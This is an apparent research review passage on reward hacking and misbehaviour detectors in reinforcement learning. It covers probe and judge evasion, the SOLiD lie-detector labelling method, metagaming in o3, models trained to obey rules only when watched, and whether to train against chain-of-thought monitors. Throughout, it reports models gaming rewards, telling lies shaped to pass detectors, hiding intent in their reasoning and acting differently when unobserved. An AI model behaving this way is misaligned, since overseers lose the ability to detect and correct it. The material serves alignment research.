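Part of such a fall in accuracy may occur because more of the answers cheat. Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate on a validation set in which about 40% of answers cheated, but it caught only 67% of the cheating answers. If every answer cheated, its accuracy would therefore be 67%, even without evasion. GLM 5.1's accuracy would fall by a similar amount. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash would lose only about five and three points, so the changing mix of answers cannot explain most of their loss. It is more likely that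 the judges share blind spots, as their correlated errors in other judging tasks would suggest. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger or better-prompted judges might not share them.

More capable judges lost less accuracy when used in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost identical error rates beforehand, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Applying the inequality to the initial error rates would have predicted no difference. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

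A model's reasoning gives a monitor more to read, but it can also become a target of optimisation. According to Wong and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising reasoning that a monitor flags can fail to stop reward hacking and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

### Penalties, screening and the strength of the signal

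Wong and colleagues implemented screening in RL by excluding flagged answers from the comparison within each group, so those answers did not change the probability of any output.

A hypothetical group of 16 answers shows what this changes. Six answers cheat, and the detector catches four of them. Three honest answers are correct and seven are wrong, with no false alarms. The table gives each kind's reward relative to the group average, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. (It leaves out GRPO's rescaling by the spread of rewards.)

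| Answer | Penalty of 3.0 | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, missed (2) | +2.06 | +1.75 |
| Cheating, caught (4) | −0.94 | 0 |
| Honest and correct (3) | +2.06 | +1.75 |
| Honest and wrong (7) | −0.94 | −1.25 |
| Average over all cheating | +0.06 | +0.58 |

With the penalty, cheating overall gets almost no reinforcement, but missed cheating earns 3 points more than caught cheating. Screening narrows that gap to 1.75, which weakens the pressure to evade the detector. But it also removes the pressure against cheating, so any cheating the detector misses makes cheating more common.

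The experiments are consistent with this account. Screening with a probe eliminated representation drift, but policies still learned to cheat by writing text that the probe already misjudged. Screening with judges did not help.

More surprisingly, screening with correct labels failed in four of ten runs. Screening left in correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, as well as failed attempts to overwrite them, because the labels counted neither as cheating. The correct solutions earned full reward, so training could reinforce overwriting tests along with solving the task. Even a perfect detector of a narrowly defined misbehaviour may therefore let the underlying habit grow.

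Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty signal, measured as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged. Stronger signals correlated with less hacking (−0.65 across configurations) and, for probes, more weakly with greater drift towards lower scores (−0.24). Light or infrequent penalties did not suppress cheating. In those runs, cheating earned more reward even with the penalties, as the inequality predicts for a penalty of 1.5, so the policy could gain from cheating without evading the detector.

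Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When a penalty proportional to the probe's score had a weight of 6.0, four runs in ten collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. At that weight, raising the probe's score by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.6 points, which is as much as an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success gains on average from being correct. An empty answer that scores 0.1 lower on the probe is then worth as much as that attempt. These collapses were rare overall, affecting 12 of the study's 670 runs, and two of those 12 had no connection with evading a detector.

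*hacktrace*, a separate study, also found that this kind of penalty can fail or hold depending on its strength and the detector behind it. The study continued RL on coding tasks and compared two probes as detectors, one trained on what the code did and the other called a self-report probe. With a penalty of 1, over steps 260 to 360, cheating made up 0.0% of the answers that passed the visible tests when the first probe was used and 50.9% when the self-report probe was used. With a penalty of 10, both rates stayed below 1%. A simpler detector based on word statistics failed because the policy changed its wording. These penalties are on a different reward scale from those in the coding environment above, and the cheating rates are based on another language model's labels rather than a direct test.

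### Easier problems and redesigned detectors

According to the inequality, lowering Δ by making honest work more rewarding should also reduce cheating. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the hard coding problems with easier ones. The starting model solved 20% of the standard training set and 49% of the easiest one. With a penalty of 3.0, that increase in solve rate lowers the break-even value of TPR − FPR from 0.80 to 0.51.

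On the easiest problem set, the model hacked in only 60% of runs without a detector, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking took hold about 70 steps later on average. Hacking was also less common on the easier problems in runs with a detector. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented hacking in some runs rather than only delaying it.

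Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other environments. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions, each of which ends with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. A policy that always agreed with the patient would earn 0.75 on average, so one that ignored the suggestion would have to be right three times in four to earn as much. In the other environment, the model writes short biographies for a reward that counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and it learns to invent facts.

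For both tasks, the redesign combined easier prompts, a lower threshold that caught more misbehaviour, and either a more capable judge or screening instead of a probe penalty.

| Environment and detector | Original design | Redesigned version: change in misbehaviour compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
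| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

The medical probe shows that even a poor detector can help. At the redesigned threshold, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of acceptable ones, and the policy learned only from the answers that weren't flagged. Together with the easier questions, this screening reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by 1.2 points.

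The biography probe did much worse, although it had looked slightly better in advance. It caught 68% of the invented biographies in its test set, but only about 30% of those the policy produced as the behaviour rapidly became more common. This is the study's clearest case of a TPR that didn't carry over to the misbehaviour the policy produced.

Wong and colleagues write that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. This seems to conflict with their medical result, where the redesigned judge reduced sycophancy to the level of the model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. Both can be true if "fully" means reducing misbehaviour to zero, since even the starting model sometimes agreed with a wrong diagnosis, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Their general statement fits the biography task better, where the policy trained with the redesigned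 judge stopped padding its answers with invented facts, but only 32% of its claims were accurate, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

The redesigned thresholds also relied on labelled examples from each task, which a developer facing an unknown kind of misbehaviour wouldn't have. All of these results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers could measure. A larger model might find subtler ways to cheat, or it might cheat less because it can solve more problems honestly.

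### Blind search or a strategy?

The policy can learn this evasion without any internal representation of the detector. Hundreds of training steps that reinforce whatever the detector misses can produce answers that look carefully designed to evade it.

Strictly defined, adversarial Goodhart also requires the model to have an aim of its own, represent the detector in some way, and choose its outputs because of how it expects the detector to respond. Such a model might evade a detector on its first attempt, without the trial and error that shows up as a gradual change in training. It could also behave well for as long as it expected detection.

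One way to tell whether a policy acts on its picture of the grader or was shaped by blind search is to change what the model believes about the grader and nothing else. Only the first kind of policy should then behave differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The documents describe both preferences because a model told only about the grader's might infer that the developer wants the same thing.

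They applied the test to checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. RL had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

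Other evidence of such reasoning is harder to interpret. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as the same RL run went on. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training, and they say the model's written reasoning does not directly show why it misbehaved in their tests. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* disputes that the published transcripts show metagaming.

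In one test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 55% of samples at a late checkpoint to 3% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to under 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model learned to behave for the right reasons or stopped stating its reasoning about oversight. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

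The nearest thing to a demonstration of adversarial Goodhart comes from a model built for the purpose. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 the aim of helping as many people as possible over time, and taught it to see rules as means to an end and to recognise when it was being monitored. The training data contained no examples of behaving differently when unwatched. They then ran RL in three environments, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful to users, such as a rule to recommend the expensive plan. Every training episode was monitored, so always obeying the rule earned the same reward as obeying it only when watched.

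RL made the model's obedience depend much more on whether it was watched. The gap between watched and unwatched obedience grew from 10 to 95 percentage points in the sales environment, from 1 to 61 in a coding environment and from 18 to 43 in one about answering sensitive questions. In at least 92% of the watched episodes, the model reasoned about obedience as a way to deal with oversight. After the same RL, a control model without the implanted aim showed no such gap in two environments. It showed some gap in the third, but its reasoning suggested that it was following rules rather than thinking about oversight.

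This supports the view that the aim matters, since both models received the same reward. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training would produce. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits because they expected them to lead to this behaviour, and the control received much less fine-tuning. The full pattern reappeared in one other model and part of it in a second, but it did not reappear in the Nemotron models. The behaviour also exploited missing oversight rather than a detector's mistakes.

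The evasion that Wong and colleagues measured seems to have come from blind search. Their policy was small and wrote no reasoning, it first adopted cheating that the detectors already missed, and it did not exploit some of the judge's largest weaknesses. It could still have been following a strategy, since a model could represent its detector without showing it. The o3 results make that possibility more serious for larger models, but they concern beliefs about a grader, and nobody has yet run that test on a policy trained against a misbehaviour detector.

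## How do a lie detector's accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty change the outcome?

In the coding environment, the detector's output directly changed the reward on each answer. A developer can also use a detector earlier, to help label preference data, and then train on the labels alone. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether this produces honest models or models whose lies evade the detector. Both happened, depending on the detector's TPR, the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty.

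### How the detector affects the labels

The method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers usually prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. Expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth, but the developer cannot afford to have them read everything. The method has four steps:

1. Expensive labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive. The developer fits a probe to the original model's activations on these answers, taken from the middle layer at the last token.
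2. The developer runs the probe on both answers in every remaining pair. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap one.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the answers that the labellers preferred. The result is the reference model for the KL penalty.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the labelled pairs and runs RL against it with GRPO. Alternatively, DPO trains the policy on the pairs directly.

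The probe is not used in training after the second step. It reads only the original model's activations on a fixed set of texts, so the representation drift that Wong and colleagues observed does not help the policy evade detection. To do that, the policy has to write lies that resemble the ones the probe missed.

Lies are usually hard to label, so Cundy and Gleave built a dataset, DolusChat, in which the prompt contains the relevant facts. Frontier language models wrote its roughly 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt with several pieces of information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a fault has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive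 if the prompt directly contradicts it, so the label doesn't depend on what the model believes. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples for the probe, 90% for preference training and 5% for the final test.

They simulated the labellers by assigning a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. The truthful answer then wins a comparison with probability:

exp(R_truth) / [exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)]

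By this formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for a detected lie, but Hollinsworth and colleagues, who use the same rewards, give 12%.

### Lying when it should not pay

A model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2 points when a lie passes and −1 when it doesn't, so its average reward is:

2(1 − TPR) − TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR

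Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for telling the truth only if the TPR is below one third. This follows from the earlier incentive inequality, but the FPR drops out because a truthful answer earns 1 point whether or not the detector flags it.

In the experiments, policies mostly lied even at much higher TPRs. With GRPO, they lied in more than 85% of their answers once the TPR fell below roughly 70% to 75%. At a TPR of 70%, indiscriminate lies would earn −0.1 points on average, so training seems to have found the kinds of lie that the detector misses. The detector scores support this. A policy trained with a TPR of 57% lied on 93 of 100 test prompts, and almost all its answers scored below the threshold used in labelling.

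The calculation assumes that the policy receives the labelling rewards, but it receives the output of a reward model trained only on which answer won each comparison. If the reward model couldn't distinguish passing lies from flagged ones, it would learn only how often lies win overall. Lies win more than half of comparisons when the TPR is below about 38%, close to the first break-even point. A reward model could also overrate some lies, but that alone would not explain why the policy's lies scored so low on the detector.

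One test prompt concerns a virtual museum exhibit that praises a company for reaching net-zero emissions, an achievement the assistant made up. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The detector gave the dataset's plain "yes" a score above 0.9999, and similar lies in Russian and in verse scored above 0.999. A policy trained with a detector TPR of about 68% replied that the exhibit was based on public reports and needed no independent verification. That answer scored 0.0006, low enough to pass easily, though far higher than the roughly 0.00000002 for the dataset's truthful answer.

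The policy trained at a TPR of 57% showed the same pattern. Many of its lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, which is expected if an undetected lie earns the same labelling reward however low its score. A lower threshold would still catch many of these lies, but it would also raise more false alarms.

The exact TPR below which policies mostly lie is uncertain. In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave put it nearer 60% for the same reward model. When they trained a stronger reward model directly on the values 2, 1 and −1, policies became mostly honest only above about 75%. A better reward model can therefore make the policy less honest, because it better represents the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies.

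A high TPR also makes that preference harder to learn. At a TPR of 70%, about 17,500 of the 58,500 lies in the preference data go undetected, compared with fewer than 600 at 99%. The stronger reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies at a TPR of 70% and 35% at 88%. The policy's rate of lying fell much further, from about 90% to 25%, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that the drop in recognition fully explains this. One possibility is that the policy needs to find only a few kinds of lie that the reward model rates above the truth, because it can use them on many prompts even if the reward model fails to recognise most other undetected lies.

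### Why on-policy exploration matters

With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs and rose gradually as the TPR fell. One DPO policy, trained with a TPR of 82%, lied on 15% of test prompts. The original model lied 22% of the time, so the DPO policies that lied most were about as deceptive as the model was before training. The best GRPO policies did at least as well as the DPO ones, and one trained with a TPR of 95% lied on 8% of test prompts.

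Both algorithms used the same labelled pairs. DPO is off-policy, meaning it trains on answers written in advance, in this case by other models. GRPO is on-policy, so the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them.

Suppose a policy lies in 20% of its answers and the detector would miss one lie in five, so 4% of the answers are lies that would pass. GRPO generated eight answers to each prompt, which gives a 28% chance (1 − 0.96⁸) that at least one is such a lie. If the reward model recognises the lie as one that would pass, it gives that answer the highest reward in the group, and the update makes similar answers more probable. Later groups contain more of these lies, so GRPO can compare more variations and reinforce the ones that score best.

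DPO also trains on lies that the detector misses. At a TPR of 80%, about 11,700 of its pairs contain one. But each lie is a fixed text paired with a single alternative, so DPO gets no information about how a different wording would have scored. It can still learn the overall rate at which lies win comparisons, which is about 24% at that TPR. Cundy and Gleave found that DPO's rate of lying was much closer to this kind of overall rate than GRPO's was.

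The comparison doesn't fully isolate exploration, because GRPO, unlike DPO, also uses a separate reward model. Choosing DPO may also reduce performance, since on-policy methods usually do better in post-training. DolusChat has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiments cannot show how much performance a developer would give up for the extra honesty.

### What the KL penalty protects

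The strength of the KL penalty had a large effect on GRPO policies when the detector's TPR was about 68%. When the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β increased, the rate of lying fell towards zero. With a TPR of about 91%, changing β had much less effect. Changing β made no significant difference for DPO.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect depends on the TPR. Suppose 5% of the reference model's answers are passing lies and the rest are truthful. If the reward model scores passing lies higher than truthful answers by a, the reweighting used in earlier examples multiplies the odds of a lie by exp(a/β). If the reward model favours the truth, a is negative.

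| β | Lies, if rated 0.3 above the truth | Lies, if rated 0.3 below the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.01% |

At a TPR of 68%, the reward model was trained on many examples in which a lie was preferred, so this is probably closer to the first case, where only the penalty keeps lying rare. At 91%, there were few such examples, and a weak penalty does little harm if the reward model scores lies below truthful responses. These are the policies that training would reach if it fully optimised the objective, but real training may stop earlier.

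The KL penalty helps here only because the reference model is mostly honest, so it already has much of the behaviour that the developer wants to keep. In the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found two independent predictors of the final rate of undetected lying: how often the reference model told undetected lies and how strongly the reward model preferred such lies to the truth. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the two effects did not differ significantly in size, although some sets were too small to reveal a difference.

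Weak penalties also damage the writing. At a β of 0.001, every answer followed the same template, opening with a note about responding cautiously and then citing "initial reports". A developer would probably notice the template, but at the default β of 0.1 the answers were varied and fluent. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of frontier models would accept a penalty strong enough to help, since reasoning-model training tends to use ever lower values of β.

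A developer may not be able to use a particular KL divergence as a safety limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 0.15 nats. When they fixed β instead, the divergence varied widely between runs, but the rates of undetected deception were almost the same.

### Does the method work better on larger models?

In a follow-up published in June 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested SOLiD on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on smaller Qwen models. Larger models could have made SOLiD work better or worse, because they give more accurate detectors but also reward models that can learn the labellers' weaknesses from fewer examples.

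The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that a GPT-4o judge classified as deceptive and that scored below a fixed detector threshold of 0.999. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR) during labelling was 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% or more. For Qwen, it was clear at TPRs of 90% or more and not significant at 70% or less.

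This encouraging trend may be due in large part to how honest the models were at the start. Before this training, the smallest models lied in around 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%. At TPRs of 80% or lower, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies over honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the greater honesty of larger reference models compensated for this. If so, a large model that started out less honest might not show the same benefit.

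Using a larger model also did not make up for a poor detector. The 70-billion-parameter model lied on 78% of test prompts after training on its own answers with a detector that had a TPR of 60%.

Overall, deception rose less steeply in the follow-up as the TPR fell than it had in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes are that the follow-up controlled divergence differently and trained its reward models for half as long. They also changed the judge. The earlier prompt asked GPT-4o to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", while the new one added an "ambiguous" category and explicitly counted omitting important details as deception.

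The two judges differed most on a trained policy:

| Llama 8B model | Earlier judge: deceptive | New judge: deceptive | Disagreements where a person sided with the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Policy trained with a TPR of 70% | 57.5% | 74.0% | 28 of 33 |

The trained policy often played down a problem or changed the subject. When asked whether a museum was ready for a gala, it described a new desk but did not mention that a prized Ming vase was probably counterfeit. The earlier judge classified this answer as truthful. Although this judge was not used in training, it missed more lies from the trained policy than from the original model. The 2025 results may therefore understate how often the evasive policies lied.

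### Moving the detector to new data

A developer may have no labelled lies from the task they want to train on. To test this case, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on either MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, or a small set of true and false factual statements, then used the probes to label DolusChat. At high TPRs, the resulting policies told about as few undetected lies as policies trained with the original detector.

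The problem was false alarms. At a true positive rate of 90%, the detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. For Llama, the detector trained on MASK flagged 3.7% and the one trained on factual statements flagged 14%. For Qwen, detectors trained on MASK flagged 43% to 67% of truthful answers.

These false positives don't directly favour lying, because an expensive labeller reads each flagged answer and gives a truthful one its usual reward. But the extra reading removes much of the saving from using a detector. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 answers were lies, expensive labellers would read about 107 answers with the original Qwen detector and between 477 and 693 with the transferred ones. The developer also couldn't check that the TPR was still 90% on the new task without labelled lies from that task.

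Similar problems arise when the topic stays the same but a different model writes the answers. DolusChat's answers come from frontier models. To collect on-policy lies, meaning lies written by the model in training, Hollinsworth and colleagues often added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" and kept the answers that a second model confirmed were lies. A detector trained on the frontier models' text flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at high TPRs. Training the detector on the model's own answers greatly reduced these false alarms.

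Even then, the detectors missed most of the lies that the models told without being instructed to. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of these lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. The overall TPR doesn't reflect this because such lies made up only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. If those detection rates applied in training, an uninstructed lie would earn more than 1.7 points on average, so the policy could gain reward by lying without learning to evade the detector.

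Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken. The spontaneous lies were subtle, relying on omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Some may not be lies. Some instructed lies came with stage directions such as a nervous smile, which may have made them easier to detect.

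### Reducing the cost of reliable labels

A developer could skip the detector and send a random sample of answers to expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches for 120,000 answers, 10% of which are lies. Finding 300 lies to train a basic probe takes about 3,000 expensive labels. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the probe then flags 15,000 answers for labelling, which brings the total to 18,000. Labelling 18,000 random answers instead would catch only 15% of lies, so lying would still earn an average reward of 1.55. (Cundy and Gleave print 1.475, but their formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, indiscriminate lying earns an average of −0.4, so SOLiD is the better option if the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector.

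A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, uses expensive labellers only to train the probe. Every flagged answer then gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. In the main 2025 dataset, this would save about 48,600 expensive labels at a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. However, false alarms now affect the reward. If the detector caught every lie but also flagged many truthful answers, the best policy would be to tell the truth in a way that avoids false alarms.

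The evidence on this risk is mixed. In 2025, SOLiD-Defer gave results similar to the standard method at most true positive rates (TPRs), but one policy lied much more often at a TPR of 95%. Cundy and Gleave suggested that the reward model might have learned something useful about the detector from its false alarms. The follow-up did not reproduce the increase in lying, even with a detector trained on MASK that flagged roughly half of truthful answers.

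The method may tolerate so many false alarms because the labels, though much noisier, still favour honesty. According to the labelling formula, at a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 50%, the truthful answer wins about 69% of comparisons if the errors on the two answers in a pair are independent. Under standard SOLiD, it wins 87%. Another possible reason, which Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that clearly honest answers may get higher rewards than ambiguous ones, so the penalties could push the policy towards plainer honesty.

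### How the setting differs from ordinary training

All of these training runs used DolusChat or answers to its prompts. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter on other datasets but think the TPR at which lying takes over will vary. Every comparison also pairs a truthful answer with a lie. In ordinary preference data, both answers are often honest, and labellers choose between them on quality. Undetected lies would be rarer in such data, which might make the preference for them harder to learn, but the labels would also teach the model less about avoiding lies.

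The lies are also unusually easy to check because the prompt contains the facts. A language model that reads the conversation can spot most of them and would probably do better than a probe, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. Probes would be more useful where the text doesn't reveal the relevant facts, but neither study tested that case. They also didn't test models that write out their reasoning, or RL on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which makes up a growing share of post-training.

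Finally, earlier training had encouraged the models to be honest. A strong KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, so it would be much less useful if that model already told lies that the detector missed.

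## Should a detector be used for training or kept back for testing?

In SOLiD, the detector helps to label the training data. A developer could instead use the detector only to accept or reject the finished model. This sacrifices a training signal to keep a test that the model has had no chance to learn. Researchers disagree about when this is worthwhile, especially for detectors that read a model's reasoning or activations.

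### Rejecting models or training them to pass

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that using a detector for training is very different from using it for testing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

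Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each and discards every model that fails. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes.

If the training objective instead penalises failing the test, training can make the small change that turns a failure into a pass. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10% of them are aligned.

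The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, given the stated rates and independent random draws from the list. The 10% is a guess about gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve its score on the objective. The guess is that gradient descent would make a misaligned model pass the detector without changing its aims, because that takes a smaller change to the model. This is plausible for a penalty applied near the end of training. A penalty applied from the start might change which aims the model develops, and the example's numbers don't rule this out.

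Bayes' rule covers both cases if each quantity can depend on how the developer trains:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds of alignment before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The first two rows of the table are MacDermott's cases, and the last two use made-up numbers.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Average runs per pass | Aligned among passing models |
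|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for testing | 10% | 90% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Trained on, no change in aims | 10% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on, some change in aims | 30% | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | 45% |
| Trained on, large change in aims | 60% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |

In the bottom row, the test is useless because every model passes it, yet the developer has better odds of ending up with an aligned model than in the top row. Training on the test is worthwhile if it improves the odds of alignment by more than it weakens the test. In this example, it would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to over 50% to make up for making the test useless.

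Keeping a detector back for testing is also of little use to a developer who cannot act on a failed test. A developer who has the budget for only one run, and will deploy the model whatever the test result, has a 10% chance of an aligned model in the top row and a 30% chance in the third.

### What the 50% depends on

The calculation treats each training idea as an independent draw. But the ideas come from the same research community, and two runs may differ only in a few settings, so their outcomes may well be correlated.

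In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the test's errors are independent from run to run, a model that passes on the first try has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance. After two failures and a pass, the chance is 1.2%. A developer who retries until something passes gets an aligned model 10% of the time, no better than by training against the test. Each failure is evidence against the whole approach, so the developer has to consider how many models failed as well as whether the last one passed.

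The base rate may also be far lower than 10%. If 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to 2%. Passing five such tests with independent errors would raise it to 24%, but detectors often share errors.

When a model fails the test, developers usually adjust it and test it again rather than start from a new idea. Suppose each adjustment leaves the model's aims unchanged but gives it a new, independent chance of passing. With up to two attempts per idea, 19% of misaligned models pass, and the share of passing models that are aligned falls from 50% to 37%. With up to ten attempts, 65% of misaligned models pass, and the share falls to 15%. Enough rounds of adjustment therefore have much the same effect as training on the test.

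Machine learning developers already encounter this kind of overfitting when they tune models on validation data. It is usually much milder than overfitting to the training data, because a person trying a few dozen settings searches far less thoroughly than gradient descent does. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the problem to multiple comparisons in statistics. He proposes giving proportionally more scrutiny to models that have gone through more rounds of fine-tuning. He would also have the developer keep a set of tests that never influence training, and abort the whole process if a model fails any of them.

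### When a proxy does more good in training

Some proxies may be more useful in training than as tests. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so rewarding apparently good behaviour could teach it to behave well. If the model's aims then become hard to change, they may persist as its abilities grow. By the end of training, a much stronger model might pass the same test by faking good behaviour even if no one had trained on it, so a test kept back until then might no longer work.

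It is also difficult to keep a proxy entirely out of training. Training data from the internet includes discussions of how an aligned AI should answer common test questions, and raters who prefer the more honest-sounding of two responses are applying a rough honesty detector. Developers may therefore have trained a model on signals similar to a test, even if they never trained it on the test itself.

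Other proxies are harmful to train on. Rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes favours one that hides its mistakes over an honest one with minor faults. If misaligned models become more likely than aligned ones to pass the test, rejecting the models that fail also makes the developer more likely to keep a misaligned one, and it would be better to ignore the test.

A good test may be most useful for choosing among training ideas. Suppose each idea in MacDermott's example always produces the same kind of model. The developer could train three small models per idea and keep only the ideas whose models all pass. About 99% of the remaining ideas would work, provided that the test's errors are independent across runs and that results from small models carry over to large ones. The developer would then be using failures to judge the ideas, rather than only to reject individual models.

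### The case for leaving thoughts alone

Much of the debate concerns the chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that the CoT is so valuable for testing because many dangerous plans would take a long series of reasoning steps, and current models seem unable to do much of such reasoning without writing it down. A model that planned something harmful would therefore probably leave a readable record.

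Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on what their tools reveal about that process. He calls breaking this rule the "Most Forbidden Technique".

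The argument for keeping a chain-of-thought (CoT) detector out of training has force even if evasion is not the most likely outcome. If training does teach the model to evade the detector, the reasoning and the detector's score will both look clean, so the developer can't tell that training has failed. If the developer leaves the CoT alone, the misbehaviour stays visible and they can still find and fix its cause, for instance by repairing an exploitable training task.

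The best-known evidence is an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a model trained against a CoT monitor kept reward hacking but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports Josh Levy's observation that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues restricted the monitor deliberately, to isolate the effect on the CoT. As a result, the monitor did not penalise the hack itself, and the model only had to hide its intent. If the monitor had also seen the model's actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both places.

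John Wentworth extends the objection to outputs, arguing that training on human judgements of a model's answers already rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are the ones people cannot see. This position is more consistent than objecting only to training on a model's thoughts, but it rules out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and honest. Wentworth would prefer to learn enough about a model's internal concepts to write the intended aim directly into the model, which nobody can yet do.

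### The case for studying it

Neel Nanda starts from the same observation as Wentworth but draws the opposite conclusion. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training applies optimisation pressure to some proxy for desired behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow behaviour as a proxy but forbid activations. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed.

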